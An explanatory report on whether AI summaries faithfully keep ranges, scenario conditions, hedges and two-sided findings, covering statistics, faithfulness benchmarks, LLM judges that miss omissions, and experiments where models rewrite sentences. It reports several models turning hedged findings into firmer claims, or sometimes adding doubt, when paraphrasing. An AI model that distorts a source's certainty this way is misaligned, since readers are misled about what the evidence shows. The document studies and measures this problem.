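# How faithfully AI summaries report uncertainty ranges and two-sided findings

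## What ranges, scenarios and two-sided findings say, and how a summary can lose them

An AI summary is a short version of a longer text, written by a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people now give these models scientific articles, news and medical reports. Much of what these sources contain is uncertain, and writers usually express that uncertainty carefully. They give a lowest and a highest value instead of one number, state the assumption behind a projection, report a harm alongside a benefit, or write "may" when they can't honestly write "does". A summary can keep all this, or it can reduce the finding to one alarming or reassuring number.

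Here, a range is any pair of lower and upper values for one quantity, and a point estimate is a single value for it. Different kinds of range support quite different conclusions, and much of the difficulty is that they look the same on the page.

### Four kinds of result

Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 13. The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If researchers ran very many such studies and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided every assumption behind the calculation held. Any one interval either contains the true effect or doesn't, so the 95% is not the chance that the true effect lies between 3 and 13, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The data fit 8 best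 and fit values closer to the ends of the interval less well, and an effect of 14 is not refuted merely because it falls outside.

Even trained people often misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% recognized all six as false, though other researchers have criticized the questionnaire. Summaries still have reason to keep intervals, because even a partly understood interval seems to prevent some mistakes. In another study in the review, 39% of Australian students who saw statistically non-significant results presented as significance tests took them to mean "no effect", compared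 with 13% of those who saw them as confidence intervals.

Another kind of range is the spread across models. Climate scientists run many models and look at how far the results differ. NCAR's *Chapter 7*, part of a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes this spread as intended to represent the range of possible future conditions. How well it does so depends on which models exist. Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, in *Chapter 4* of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), found that the newest models projected a wider range of warming than they considered justified after taking other evidence into account. According to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, the IPCC in effect screened the models against observed temperatures and gave less weight to those whose sensitivity to carbon dioxide fell outside the assessed range.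 The raw spread and the experts' range can therefore differ for the same quantity, so a summary has to make clear which one it is giving.

A scenario is a what-if story about the future, and CONSTRAIN's *How not to interpret the emissions scenarios in the IPCC report* stresses that it is not a forecast. The IPCC (2007) defined a projection as a model-derived estimate of future conditions, and noted that scenarios have no likelihoods attached. A projected number's scenario condition is the assumption under which it holds. In Lee and Marotzke's chapter, the very likely warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 is 0.2 to 1.0°C if emissions are very low and 2.4 to 4.8°C if they are very high. A summary that merges these ranges, which don't overlap, into "0.2 to 4.8°C" makes uncertainty about future emissions look like uncertainty about the climate.

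Turning several scenarios into one probability range requires an extra assumption about how likely each scenario is. The IPCC (2007) describes a 2001 attempt that counted every emissions scenario as equally likely, and calls this the attempt's most controversial assumption, because the scenario writers had declined to assign probabilities. People, too, drop the conditions attached to scenarios. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, complains that banks and consultants have used climate projections as if they were real predictions.

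Finally, some findings are two-sided, meaning that they include estimates that pull in opposite directions. Around Antarctica, the recovery of the ozone layer and the rise in greenhouse gases have opposite effects on the summer winds, and Lee, Marotzke and colleagues therefore expect the winds to change less in the near term than they did in the late 20th century. A reader who hears about only one of the two influences will expect too large a change.

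More data usually narrows a confidence interval, but it may do little to reconcile models built on different assumptions. It can't close the gap between two scenarios if that gap depends on what governments decide. A harm and a benefit can also offset each other without any uncertainty, because both can be known exactly.

### An invented study of jobs

The following study is invented. It used several economic models to estimate how a new technology would affect employment in one country over ten years. It found that fast adoption may displace 4 to 14% of jobs and slow adoption 1 to 5%. In both cases, new tasks may add jobs equal to 3 to 9% of the present total. Each range is the spread of the models' estimates.

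For the worst net change, subtract the largest loss from the smallest gain. For the best, subtract the smallest loss from the largest gain.

| Adoption | Jobs displaced | Jobs added | Worst net change | Best net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 to 14% | 3 to 9% | 3 − 14 = −11% | 9 − 4 = +5% |
| Slow | 1 to 5% | 3 to 9% | 3 − 5 = −2% | 9 − 1 = +8% |

These are outer bounds. Calling them 95% intervals would be a mistake, because they are derived from the study's ranges, which are spreads across models and not 95% intervals themselves.

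Even if the ranges had been 95% confidence intervals, the outer bounds would not be. A net change of −11% needs displacement at the top of its range and job creation at the bottom of its own, and such combined extremes have low probability, as the IPCC notes of climate uncertainties. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, the half-width for the net change is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths. With fast adoption, the half-widths are 5 and 3, so the net change has a half-width of √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8, around a midpoint of −3. That gives a 95% interval of roughly −8.8 to +2.8%, whereas the outer bounds of −11 to +5% would be something like a 99% interval. For slow adoption, the same calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.6 to +6.6%.

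But independence is doubtful here, because a technology that displaces more jobs may well create more new tasks too. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, the interval for fast adoption would shrink to −5 to −1%, a clear loss. If they moved in exactly opposite directions, it would widen to −11 to +5%. A person or language model with only the two published ranges cannot work out which interval is right.

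Comparing two intervals by their endpoints can reverse a conclusion about whether the results differ. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two studies with 95% intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. Subtracting opposite endpoints gives a range of −0.8 to 18.8 for the difference between the studies, which includes zero. On their assumptions, the proper 95% interval for the difference is about 0.9 to 17.1, which excludes zero.

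### Two bad summaries

An alarming one-line summary of the invented study would be "The technology will eliminate 14% of jobs." A reassuring one would be "The technology will create 6% more jobs." Both figures come from the study, where 14% is the top of one range and 6% is the middle of another. Two people who each read one of these summaries would be unlikely to realize that they had read about the same research.

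The table lists what can go wrong when summarizing a study. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may" or "suggests".

| Change | In the study | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one endpoint | 4 to 14% displaced | "14%", or "up to 14%" |
| Replacing the range by its midpoint | 3 to 9% added | "6%" |
| Dropping the condition | 4 to 14% with fast adoption, 1 to 5% with slow | "4 to 14%" |
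| Dropping the opposing estimate | Jobs lost and jobs gained | Only the losses, or only the gains |
| Deleting the hedge | "may displace" | "will displace" |
| Widening the scope | One country, ten years | No place or period |
| Adding doubt | "may displace 4 to 14%" | "It is unclear whether any jobs will go" |

The alarming line gives one endpoint and omits the condition, the opposing estimate, the hedge and the scope. The reassuring line gives a midpoint and omits all of these except the condition, which doesn't affect the number of jobs added.

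Some of these do more damage than others. "Up to 14%" is technically consistent with the study, and a midpoint is sometimes a fair substitute for a range. In the blood-pressure trial above, it is the point estimate. A midpoint is not a fair substitute for a spread across models, because it may be a value that no model produced. For ratios, it can also differ from the point estimate. Greenland and colleagues mention an interval of 0.72 to 2.88. If this is a ratio, such as one group's risk divided by another's, the usual method gives a point estimate of 1.44, while the midpoint is 1.80. Dropping the condition can be worse than either "up to" or a midpoint. The midpoints in the invented study are a net loss of 3% with fast adoption and a net gain of 3% with slow adoption, so a summary that leaves out the speed of adoption can get the direction of the effect wrong.

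Hedges and numbers are also poor substitutes for each other. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in Britain what probability the word "likely" stood for. Answers ranged from 25 to 100%, although the IPCC guidance that the word was taken from defines it as 66 to 100%. They also asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket that might pay 200 pence. Those who saw "likely" and read it as roughly 75% still asked for about 23 pence less than those who saw "75%". A summary that turns "4 to 14%" into "may displace some jobs" still conveys uncertainty but no longer shows how much. Readers may also act differently on the words than on the numbers, even when they understand the words as intended.

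The last row of the table shows the opposite error, adding doubt that the source did not express. This misreports the source just as much as adding certainty does, though someone worried about overconfident summaries might welcome a model that adds "possibly" everywhere. Belem and colleagues count shifts in both directions as certainty distortion, their term for a change in how certain a claim sounds after rewriting.

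### Faithfulness, truth and calibration

All of these are failures of faithfulness, which means agreement between a summary and its source, whether or not the source is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a summary of a news article about vaccines, which says that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The article doesn't mention such trials, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim, and the summary is unfaithful even if the claim is true.

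A summary can also be faithful to a finding that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the invented study rested on bad data and fast adoption went on to displace 30% of jobs. "In the country studied, fast adoption may displace 4 to 14% of jobs" would still be faithful to the study.

Calibration, a third property, concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This matters a great deal when someone asks a model a question, but it doesn't determine how the model will summarize. A summary should express the certainty of the study's authors, and a model with excellent calibration on quiz questions could still turn their "may" into "will". For this reason, Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration.

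The distinction also helps when a model has good reason to distrust a study. The model can report the finding as the authors stated it and then add its own comment that the data look weak, but it can't faithfully attribute that doubt to the authors.

### Which omissions matter

A summary that left nothing out would be the original text. Omission by itself therefore can't be the fault, and a usable standard has to pick out the omissions that change the message. (Automatic scores that check each sentence of a summary against the source have particular trouble here, because the missing material is in no sentence.)

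Securities law draws a similar line between half-truths and silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors sued a company that stored heavy fuel oil because it had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule they relied on covers half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information, but not pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake. Telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, while not telling them about the cake is a pure omission.

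A summary fails this test if an omission makes the rest of it misleading. A summary of the invented study could leave out the names of the economic models and pass, but it would fail if it gave the 14% without the jobs added. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, found the same problem in company filings, where a summary can be factually correct and still support a different investment decision because it drops the caveats.

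But the analogy is probably too lenient on summaries. The Court's pure omission is silence in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. Silence in a summary usually does have meaning, because readers assume that whatever was left out mattered less than what was kept. A summary that presents displacement alone as the study's main finding implies that the study found nothing comparable on the other side.

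A summary can report such findings accurately in one sentence, without numbers. For example, "In the country studied, jobs lost may outnumber jobs added or the reverse, and the estimated losses are larger if adoption is fast" omits every figure in the study but does not mislead readers about its result. "In the country studied, the technology may cut or raise total employment, and a cut is more likely if adoption is fast" would overstate the result, since the study gives no probabilities.

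## Why standard faithfulness scores miss the loss

Companies and researchers rank language models by how faithfully they summarize, and they grade most summaries with software because there are too many to read. Most common scores measure whether the source supports each claim in the summary. This is a sensible way to find invented facts, but it doesn't detect when a summary leaves out the lower end of a range.

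### How the scores work

Older scores such as ROUGE count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* found that measures of entailment agreed better than such scores with people's judgments of faithfulness. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Fast adoption may displace 4 to 14% of jobs" entails "Fast adoption may displace some jobs", but the second does not entail the first.

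To compute a typical sentence-level entailment score, a small model estimates how strongly each source sentence entails each summary sentence. A program keeps the highest estimate for each summary sentence and averages these. A source sentence that matches nothing in the summary has no effect on the score.

Other scores use question answering. One model writes questions from the summary, such as "What share of jobs may fast adoption displace?", and another answers them from the source. The score rises with the number of answers that match the summary's. If the summary doesn't mention new jobs, none of the questions will cover them. Some versions also write questions from the source and try to answer them from the summary. This measures omission, but only of what the questions cover.

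Atomic facts are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A model splits the summary into atomic facts, checks each against the source, and reports the share that the source supports. Splitting makes it easier to find one wrong detail in a long sentence, but it can also separate a number from its condition. "Fast adoption may displace up to 14% of jobs" might become "Fast adoption may displace jobs" and "The share may reach 14%", and the second statement no longer mentions fast adoption.

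Finally, an LLM judge is a language model that reads the source and the summary and grades the summary. Depending on its instructions, it may give a free-form verdict, a number, or answers to a checklist. This method is more flexible than the others and could in principle detect that half of a finding is missing.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a small entailment model could match an LLM judge on text that stays close to its source. The small model caught 92.7% of the errors that people had marked, against 91.5% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrase, it did little better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 52.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed texts it flagged and the share of good texts it left alone.

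Kumar and colleagues also describe a case involving a range, in which someone asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its reference passages did not settle the matter, but one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and potentially up to $400 to $500. An LLM judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer. This omission was easy to catch because the assistant had made a false statement about the passages. If it had answered "potentially up to $500 per square foot", it would have left out the rest of the range without stating anything false.

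### What the public benchmarks count

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a well-known leaderboard for summaries. Models summarize more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Vectara instructs them to use only the article, keep its tone and stay under 20% of its length. Its own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When Vectara launched this version of the leaderboard, just after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, that model had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

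The leaderboard also lists how often each model agrees to summarize and how long its summaries are. None of these figures measures omission. A model that wrote only one clearly supported sentence about every article could rank near the top, and the length column would be the only clue to why.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces Vectara's second leaderboard. Its LLM judge is given hallucinations that people have labeled in other summaries of the same article. This judge agrees with people notably more often than earlier automatic methods do, but it too checks for unsupported text. FaithBench, one of the newer benchmarks that Vectara mentions, used annotators who were mostly specialists in hallucination detection. They labeled unsupported passages as unwanted, benign or questionable, but had no label for omissions.

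Google's FACTS Grounding comes closer to catching the loss. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document and a request, such as to summarize it. LLM judges decide whether the document supports every claim in a model's response, and one unsupported claim fails the response. Under that rule alone, deleting a whole claim could never make a response fail and might make it pass, so a separate step disqualifies responses that don't properly address the request. One example of a disqualified response is a summary of the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy that praises it as clean and adds only that "it has some challenges too".

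This step would catch a summary of the jobs study that was too vague to be useful. It probably wouldn't catch "up to 14%", because that is a specific answer to a question about job losses. The original judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old) also weren't especially good at their main task. In a test on 402 human-labelled responses, they accepted between 32% and 56% of those that people had marked as inaccurate, even with the best prompt for each judge.

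The current version keeps the prompts and replaces the judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on it, at 74.2%, with Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. The same suite has a benchmark for questions about images that does score omission. People list the essential facts for each image, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, but did both in only 44.1%. A benchmark for documents could do the same, counting both ends of a range and the condition as essential facts.

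### The jobs study, scored twice

In the invented study, fast adoption may displace 4 to 14% of jobs. This range combines two claims, that the share is at least 4% and that it is at most 14%. The range entails each claim alone, so "at least 4%" and "up to 14%" both follow from the study. Likewise, a finding about both jobs lost and jobs added entails a sentence about either one. Strictly speaking, even "up to 50%" follows, though a judge would probably object to a number that isn't in the source.

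Other losses do break the entailment. "Will displace" doesn't follow from "may displace", a flat "14%" doesn't follow from "4 to 14%", and a claim about the whole world doesn't follow from a study of one country. An ideal entailment score would catch all of these, though real ones may miss some. Belem and colleagues checked hedges more directly, using a judge that compares how certain two texts sound.

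Dropped conditions are harder to catch, because a summary that keeps the hedge can still pass a faithfulness check. "The technology will displace 4 to 14% of jobs" clearly doesn't follow from a result that assumes fast adoption. But "the technology may displace 4 to 14% of jobs" arguably does, because adoption may be fast.

The table shows both kinds of score for six summaries. Each summary is assumed to begin "In the country studied, over ten years". The coverage score gives one point each for the lower bound of the job losses (4%), the upper bound (14%), the condition, the opposing estimate of jobs added, and the hedge.

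| Summary | Follows from the study? | Lower bound | Upper bound | Condition | Opposing estimate | Hedge | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption may displace up to 14% of jobs. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Fast adoption may displace at least 4% of jobs. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| With fast adoption, new tasks may add jobs equal to up to 9% of the present total. | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 5 |
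| Jobs lost may outnumber jobs added or the reverse, and the estimated losses are larger if adoption is fast. | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Fast adoption may displace 4 to 14% of jobs, while new tasks may add 3 to 9%. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| The technology will eliminate 14% of jobs. | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 of 5 |

A perfect entailment score would give full marks to every summary except the one that says the technology will eliminate 14% of jobs, so the alarming "up to 14%" and the reassuring "up to 9%" would score the same. Both get a coverage score of 3, which distinguishes them from the complete version but not from each other. Checking which items are missing shows which way a summary leans.

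Researchers already use coverage scores on real documents. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summaries of 100 legal cases, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. An LLM extracts each item from the model's summary and from an expert's, and compares the two. For the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.6% of the information extracted from its summaries matched the expert's, but the summaries included only 55.3% of what the expert had included. For 10 of the 12 models, the first figure was at least 10 points higher than the second, so omission was a bigger problem than invention.

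None of this concerned ranges, and the method would need some changes to handle them. Dou and colleagues give half credit when one version of a single-valued item contains the other. Under that rule, "up to 14%" would probably earn half a point against "4 to 14%", which seems generous if omitting the lower bound changes the message.

### Can a judge find what is missing?

The obvious remedy is to tell an LLM judge to look for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clinical notes of the kind that AI tools draft from doctor-patient conversations.

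A score that compares a summary with a human-written reference may fail to penalize a lost hedge when the reference has lost it too. Researchers who needed notes with known gaps couldn't use clinicians' notes as an answer key, because all 98 they checked differed materially from the transcript. In the larger group they describe, missing facts were the most common problem, followed by errors and then by what they call hardened uncertainty. In one example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

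Fox and colleagues instead listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note until it contained them, and made copies with exactly one error each. Of the resulting 500 pairs of notes, 298 had a flawed copy that lacked a fact, such as an allergy, and 202 had one with something added or altered. They tried eight versions of an LLM judge, all using one GPT-family model with no extra reasoning. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only for faithfulness or also for completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

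The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note lower than the intact version of the same note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. All of these figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where there is no intact note for comparison. When the judges saw single notes, the version that flagged the most incomplete notes (42%) also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

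The researchers also varied the prompt wording of a faithfulness judge they already used in production. The prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", which seems easy to fix.

| Treatment of omissions in the prompt | Score on pairs with an omission | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions don't count as errors | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| No mention of omissions | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
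| Instruction to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line didn't help. An explicit instruction helped somewhat, but the result was still far below the 0.886 the original prompt achieved on added or altered content. Fox and colleagues favor the explanation that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to.

Giving the judge a list of things to look for helped. One method extracts the important facts from the transcript before looking at the note, then checks the note for each fact. On held-out test pairs, a simple version scored 0.786, while the best ordinary judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65 in three runs. A fuller version, which flags a note only if a critical fact is missing, flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure and plenty of room for reasoning flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes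 and 6.2% of the complete ones. This is progress, but both methods still missed most of the incomplete notes.

More reasoning raised an ordinary judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added and altered content rose too, so reasoning alone didn't close the gap. A judge from the Gemini family showed the same gap. Checking for coverage misses other errors, because an invented fact doesn't make a note any less complete. The fuller version scored only 0.66 on added or altered content. A summary that said fast adoption "may add 4 to 14% of jobs and displace 3 to 9%" would contain every number in the study but reverse the result. Catching omissions as well as added or altered content therefore requires both kinds of check.

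This may not apply fully to ranges, because the missing items were clinical facts, and none was one end of a range. With the long prompt, the judge caught 53.3% of omissions that left no trace of the fact, but only 27.9% of those that left a fragment. Shortening "4 to 14%" to "up to 14%" seems closer to leaving a fragment, so the judge may miss it more often than a complete omission, even though it can compare the two versions. This is an analogy, but it would be easy to test directly.

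The study has other limits. The researchers planted the errors themselves, and no independent clinician confirmed that each omission was a failure of documentation. On 261 notes from commercial products, the false alarm rates of the two better methods rose to 22.4% and 44.2% at their original settings. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the notes counted as clean could contain omissions nobody had noticed.

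### Checklists for hedges and conditions

A checklist can also include the kinds of information that summaries tend to omit. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for judging summaries. Several are close to what is needed here, such as whether the summary omits "a critical qualifying condition, limitation, or exception" and whether it overstates a conclusion by dropping words such as "may" or "suggests". But nearly all the questions about certainty are about overstatement, and only one, on whether the summary reflects likelihoods accurately, would clearly cover added doubt. None of the 30 questions mentions the two ends of a range or an estimate in the opposite direction.

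The judge answers each question with a number from 1 to 10. A program averages the answers within each of five themes, and a small neural network, trained on English examples with human labels, turns the averages into a verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9% on news summaries in eight other languages, compared with 72.0% for the best competing method.

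Those figures cover faithfulness as a whole, so they don't show how often the judge caught a missing hedge or condition. Averaging could also hide such an omission, because the question about missing conditions is one of six in its theme. If its answer went from 1 to 10, the theme's average would rise by only 1.5 points.

An alternative, failing any summary that fails a single question, can reject many good summaries because small errors compound. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of good summaries, independently of the others, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good summaries will pass all ten. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge on RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers and summaries in which people had marked unsupported text.

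| Method | Faithful texts passed | Texts with hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Replacing the judge's free verdict with ten checks caught about 7% more of the bad texts but rejected about 39% more of the good ones. Many of these wrong rejections came from a check against conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports. It failed 21 or 22 of 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. Combining several passages into one answer takes a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted but the check did not. When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful texts.

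But the free verdict is poor at catching omissions. Asgari and colleagues also had judges grade security reports against an inventory of a computer system's known weaknesses. With a free verdict, Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that missed one of the planted problems, and Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. Six checks written for each system passed 95.8% of the correct reports and caught every flawed one. Strict checks therefore don't have to reject good work, but they do when they demand something the task never required. However, the person who wrote the six checks knew which problems to expect, an advantage that a general-purpose benchmark doesn't have.

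An open question can cover some of the rest. In a further test, one checklist asked whether a report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory, and this question caught every omission that the other checks had not anticipated. When a model then revised the checklist, it deleted the question as vague, and the catch rate fell to between 8 and 25%. Open questions about completeness did badly in the clinical study but worked here, probably because the inventory was already a list that the judge could check item by item. A scientific paper is more like the transcript, so someone has to make the list first.

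### Which omissions should count

Penalizing omissions could punish models for being brief, which is a partial defense of the standard scores. Fox and colleagues tried a crude method that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the good notes. When they extended their own method from critical facts to supporting ones, it caught 59% of the incomplete notes but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones, since good notes often leave out supporting facts.

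But this would justify the standard scores only if nobody could tell which omissions matter, and some evidence suggests that one can write rules for judging this. When two models graded the importance of clinical facts without guidance, their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models with a written standard reached 0.66, though the comparison isn't clean because the models and the facts also differed.

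The five-point score for the jobs study fails this test. It gives 3 points both to the summary without numbers, which fairly reports that employment could rise or fall, and to "up to 14%", which reports only one side. A better rule for this study would require a summary to include both jobs lost and jobs added, the condition and the hedge, and to give both ends of a range if it gives either. The summary without numbers and the complete one would then pass, while "up to 14%", "at least 4%" and "up to 9%" would fail because each leaves out one side of the result and one end of a range.

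Brevity isn't much of an excuse here, since the complete summary is only eight words longer than "Fast adoption may displace up to 14% of jobs." It is a better excuse when a paper has ten such results and the summary has two sentences. Someone then has to decide which results to keep and which estimates belong together, and two careful people might choose differently. Lee, Lee and colleagues avoid some of these choices by testing whether a summary changes the decision that the full document would support.

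## Rewriting experiments: do models keep the certainty of the source?

Belem and colleagues began with single sentences when they measured how often language models change the certainty of a text, partly because models are less likely to add unrelated content to something so short. Paraphrasing one sentence also doesn't require leaving anything out. If "may" becomes "does", the need for brevity can't explain the change, and nobody has to decide which omissions matter.

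### Measuring a change in certainty

The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites that sound more certain or less certain than the source. Every shift counts equally, whatever its size. Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, and 30 come out more certain, 15 less certain and 55 unchanged. Its rate is 45%, and it raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

The researchers had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each source directly with its rewrite, because scoring the texts separately and subtracting worked badly. One existing classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The texts were labeled Text A and Text B, with no indication of which was the source, and the judge chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.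 Because the order of the texts can affect an LLM judge's choice, the researchers ran each comparison twice with the order swapped. If the two runs agreed on the direction of a shift but not its size, they counted the smaller shift. If the directions were opposite, they counted the pair as a tie.

To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs of texts, with roughly 11 people judging each pair. Their agreement was low, at about 0.25 (1 would be perfect), so no one person's answers would make a good standard. Belem and colleagues therefore compared each person with the average of the others. The correlation was 0.34 for a typical person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge is a better guide to the crowd's opinion than a typical person is, but 0.47 is still modest, and many of its individual verdicts could be wrong. The low agreement also suggests that some of the shifts are too subtle for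 readers to notice reliably.

The experiments used 397 sentences reporting research findings, from the SPICED dataset, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because a classifier had rated them uncertain, so hedges were more common than in ordinary reports. Models paraphrased both kinds of sentence. They also rewrote the research findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

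### More often up than down

The first five columns of numbers show the percentage of rewrites that changed the source's certainty, starting with each model's average over the four tasks. The last two columns show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it.

| Model | Average | Research, paraphrase | Research, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Up per down, research | Up per down, X-ray |
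|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0 | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5 | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Every model was worst at keeping the source's certainty when rewriting news. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make certain wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this to "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

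Most of the ratios lie between 1.5 and 2, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often on research findings. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

Even an unbiased model could raise certainty more often than it lowers it if the sample contained many heavily hedged sentences, which have more room to become more certain than less certain. The researchers therefore ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain research findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. For X-ray sentences, the corresponding figures were 25 to 30% and, except for Llama 3.3, under 16%. Since the two groups are the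 same size, a lack of room to become less certain doesn't explain the difference.

Most of these models are small, but Belem and colleagues also tested larger ones on two of the tasks. In news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It didn't fall with size in the GPT family, where the rate for the full GPT-5.4 was 46.1%. On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

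The larger GPT model, GPT-5.4, also lowered certainty more often than it raised it. It raised certainty in 15.1% of its news rewrites, so it must have lowered certainty in 31%, twice as many. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Most, but not all, of the models in this study therefore tended to inflate certainty.

### Comparison with journalists

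SPICED also contains the news sentences that people wrote about these findings. The same judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44 to 75% of the five models' news rewrites. Belem and colleagues call this comparison uncontrolled, so it doesn't establish that models are two or three times worse than journalists. The models were given one sentence and told to rewrite it, while the journalists may have had more context and different editorial aims. Someone who has read the whole paper may have good reason to word a claim more firmly or more cautiously than one sentence of it does. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

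The human figure does count against the idea that the models merely reproduce the average habits of science journalism. (The evidence on other explanations comes later.)

### How much of this is judge noise?

In an earlier test of the judge, models rewrote research findings so that the certainty stayed the same, went down or went up. In a sample of 100 pairs of each kind, the judge detected 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases. It also marked 13 of the 100 pairs that were supposed to match as changed, 9 upward and 4 downward.

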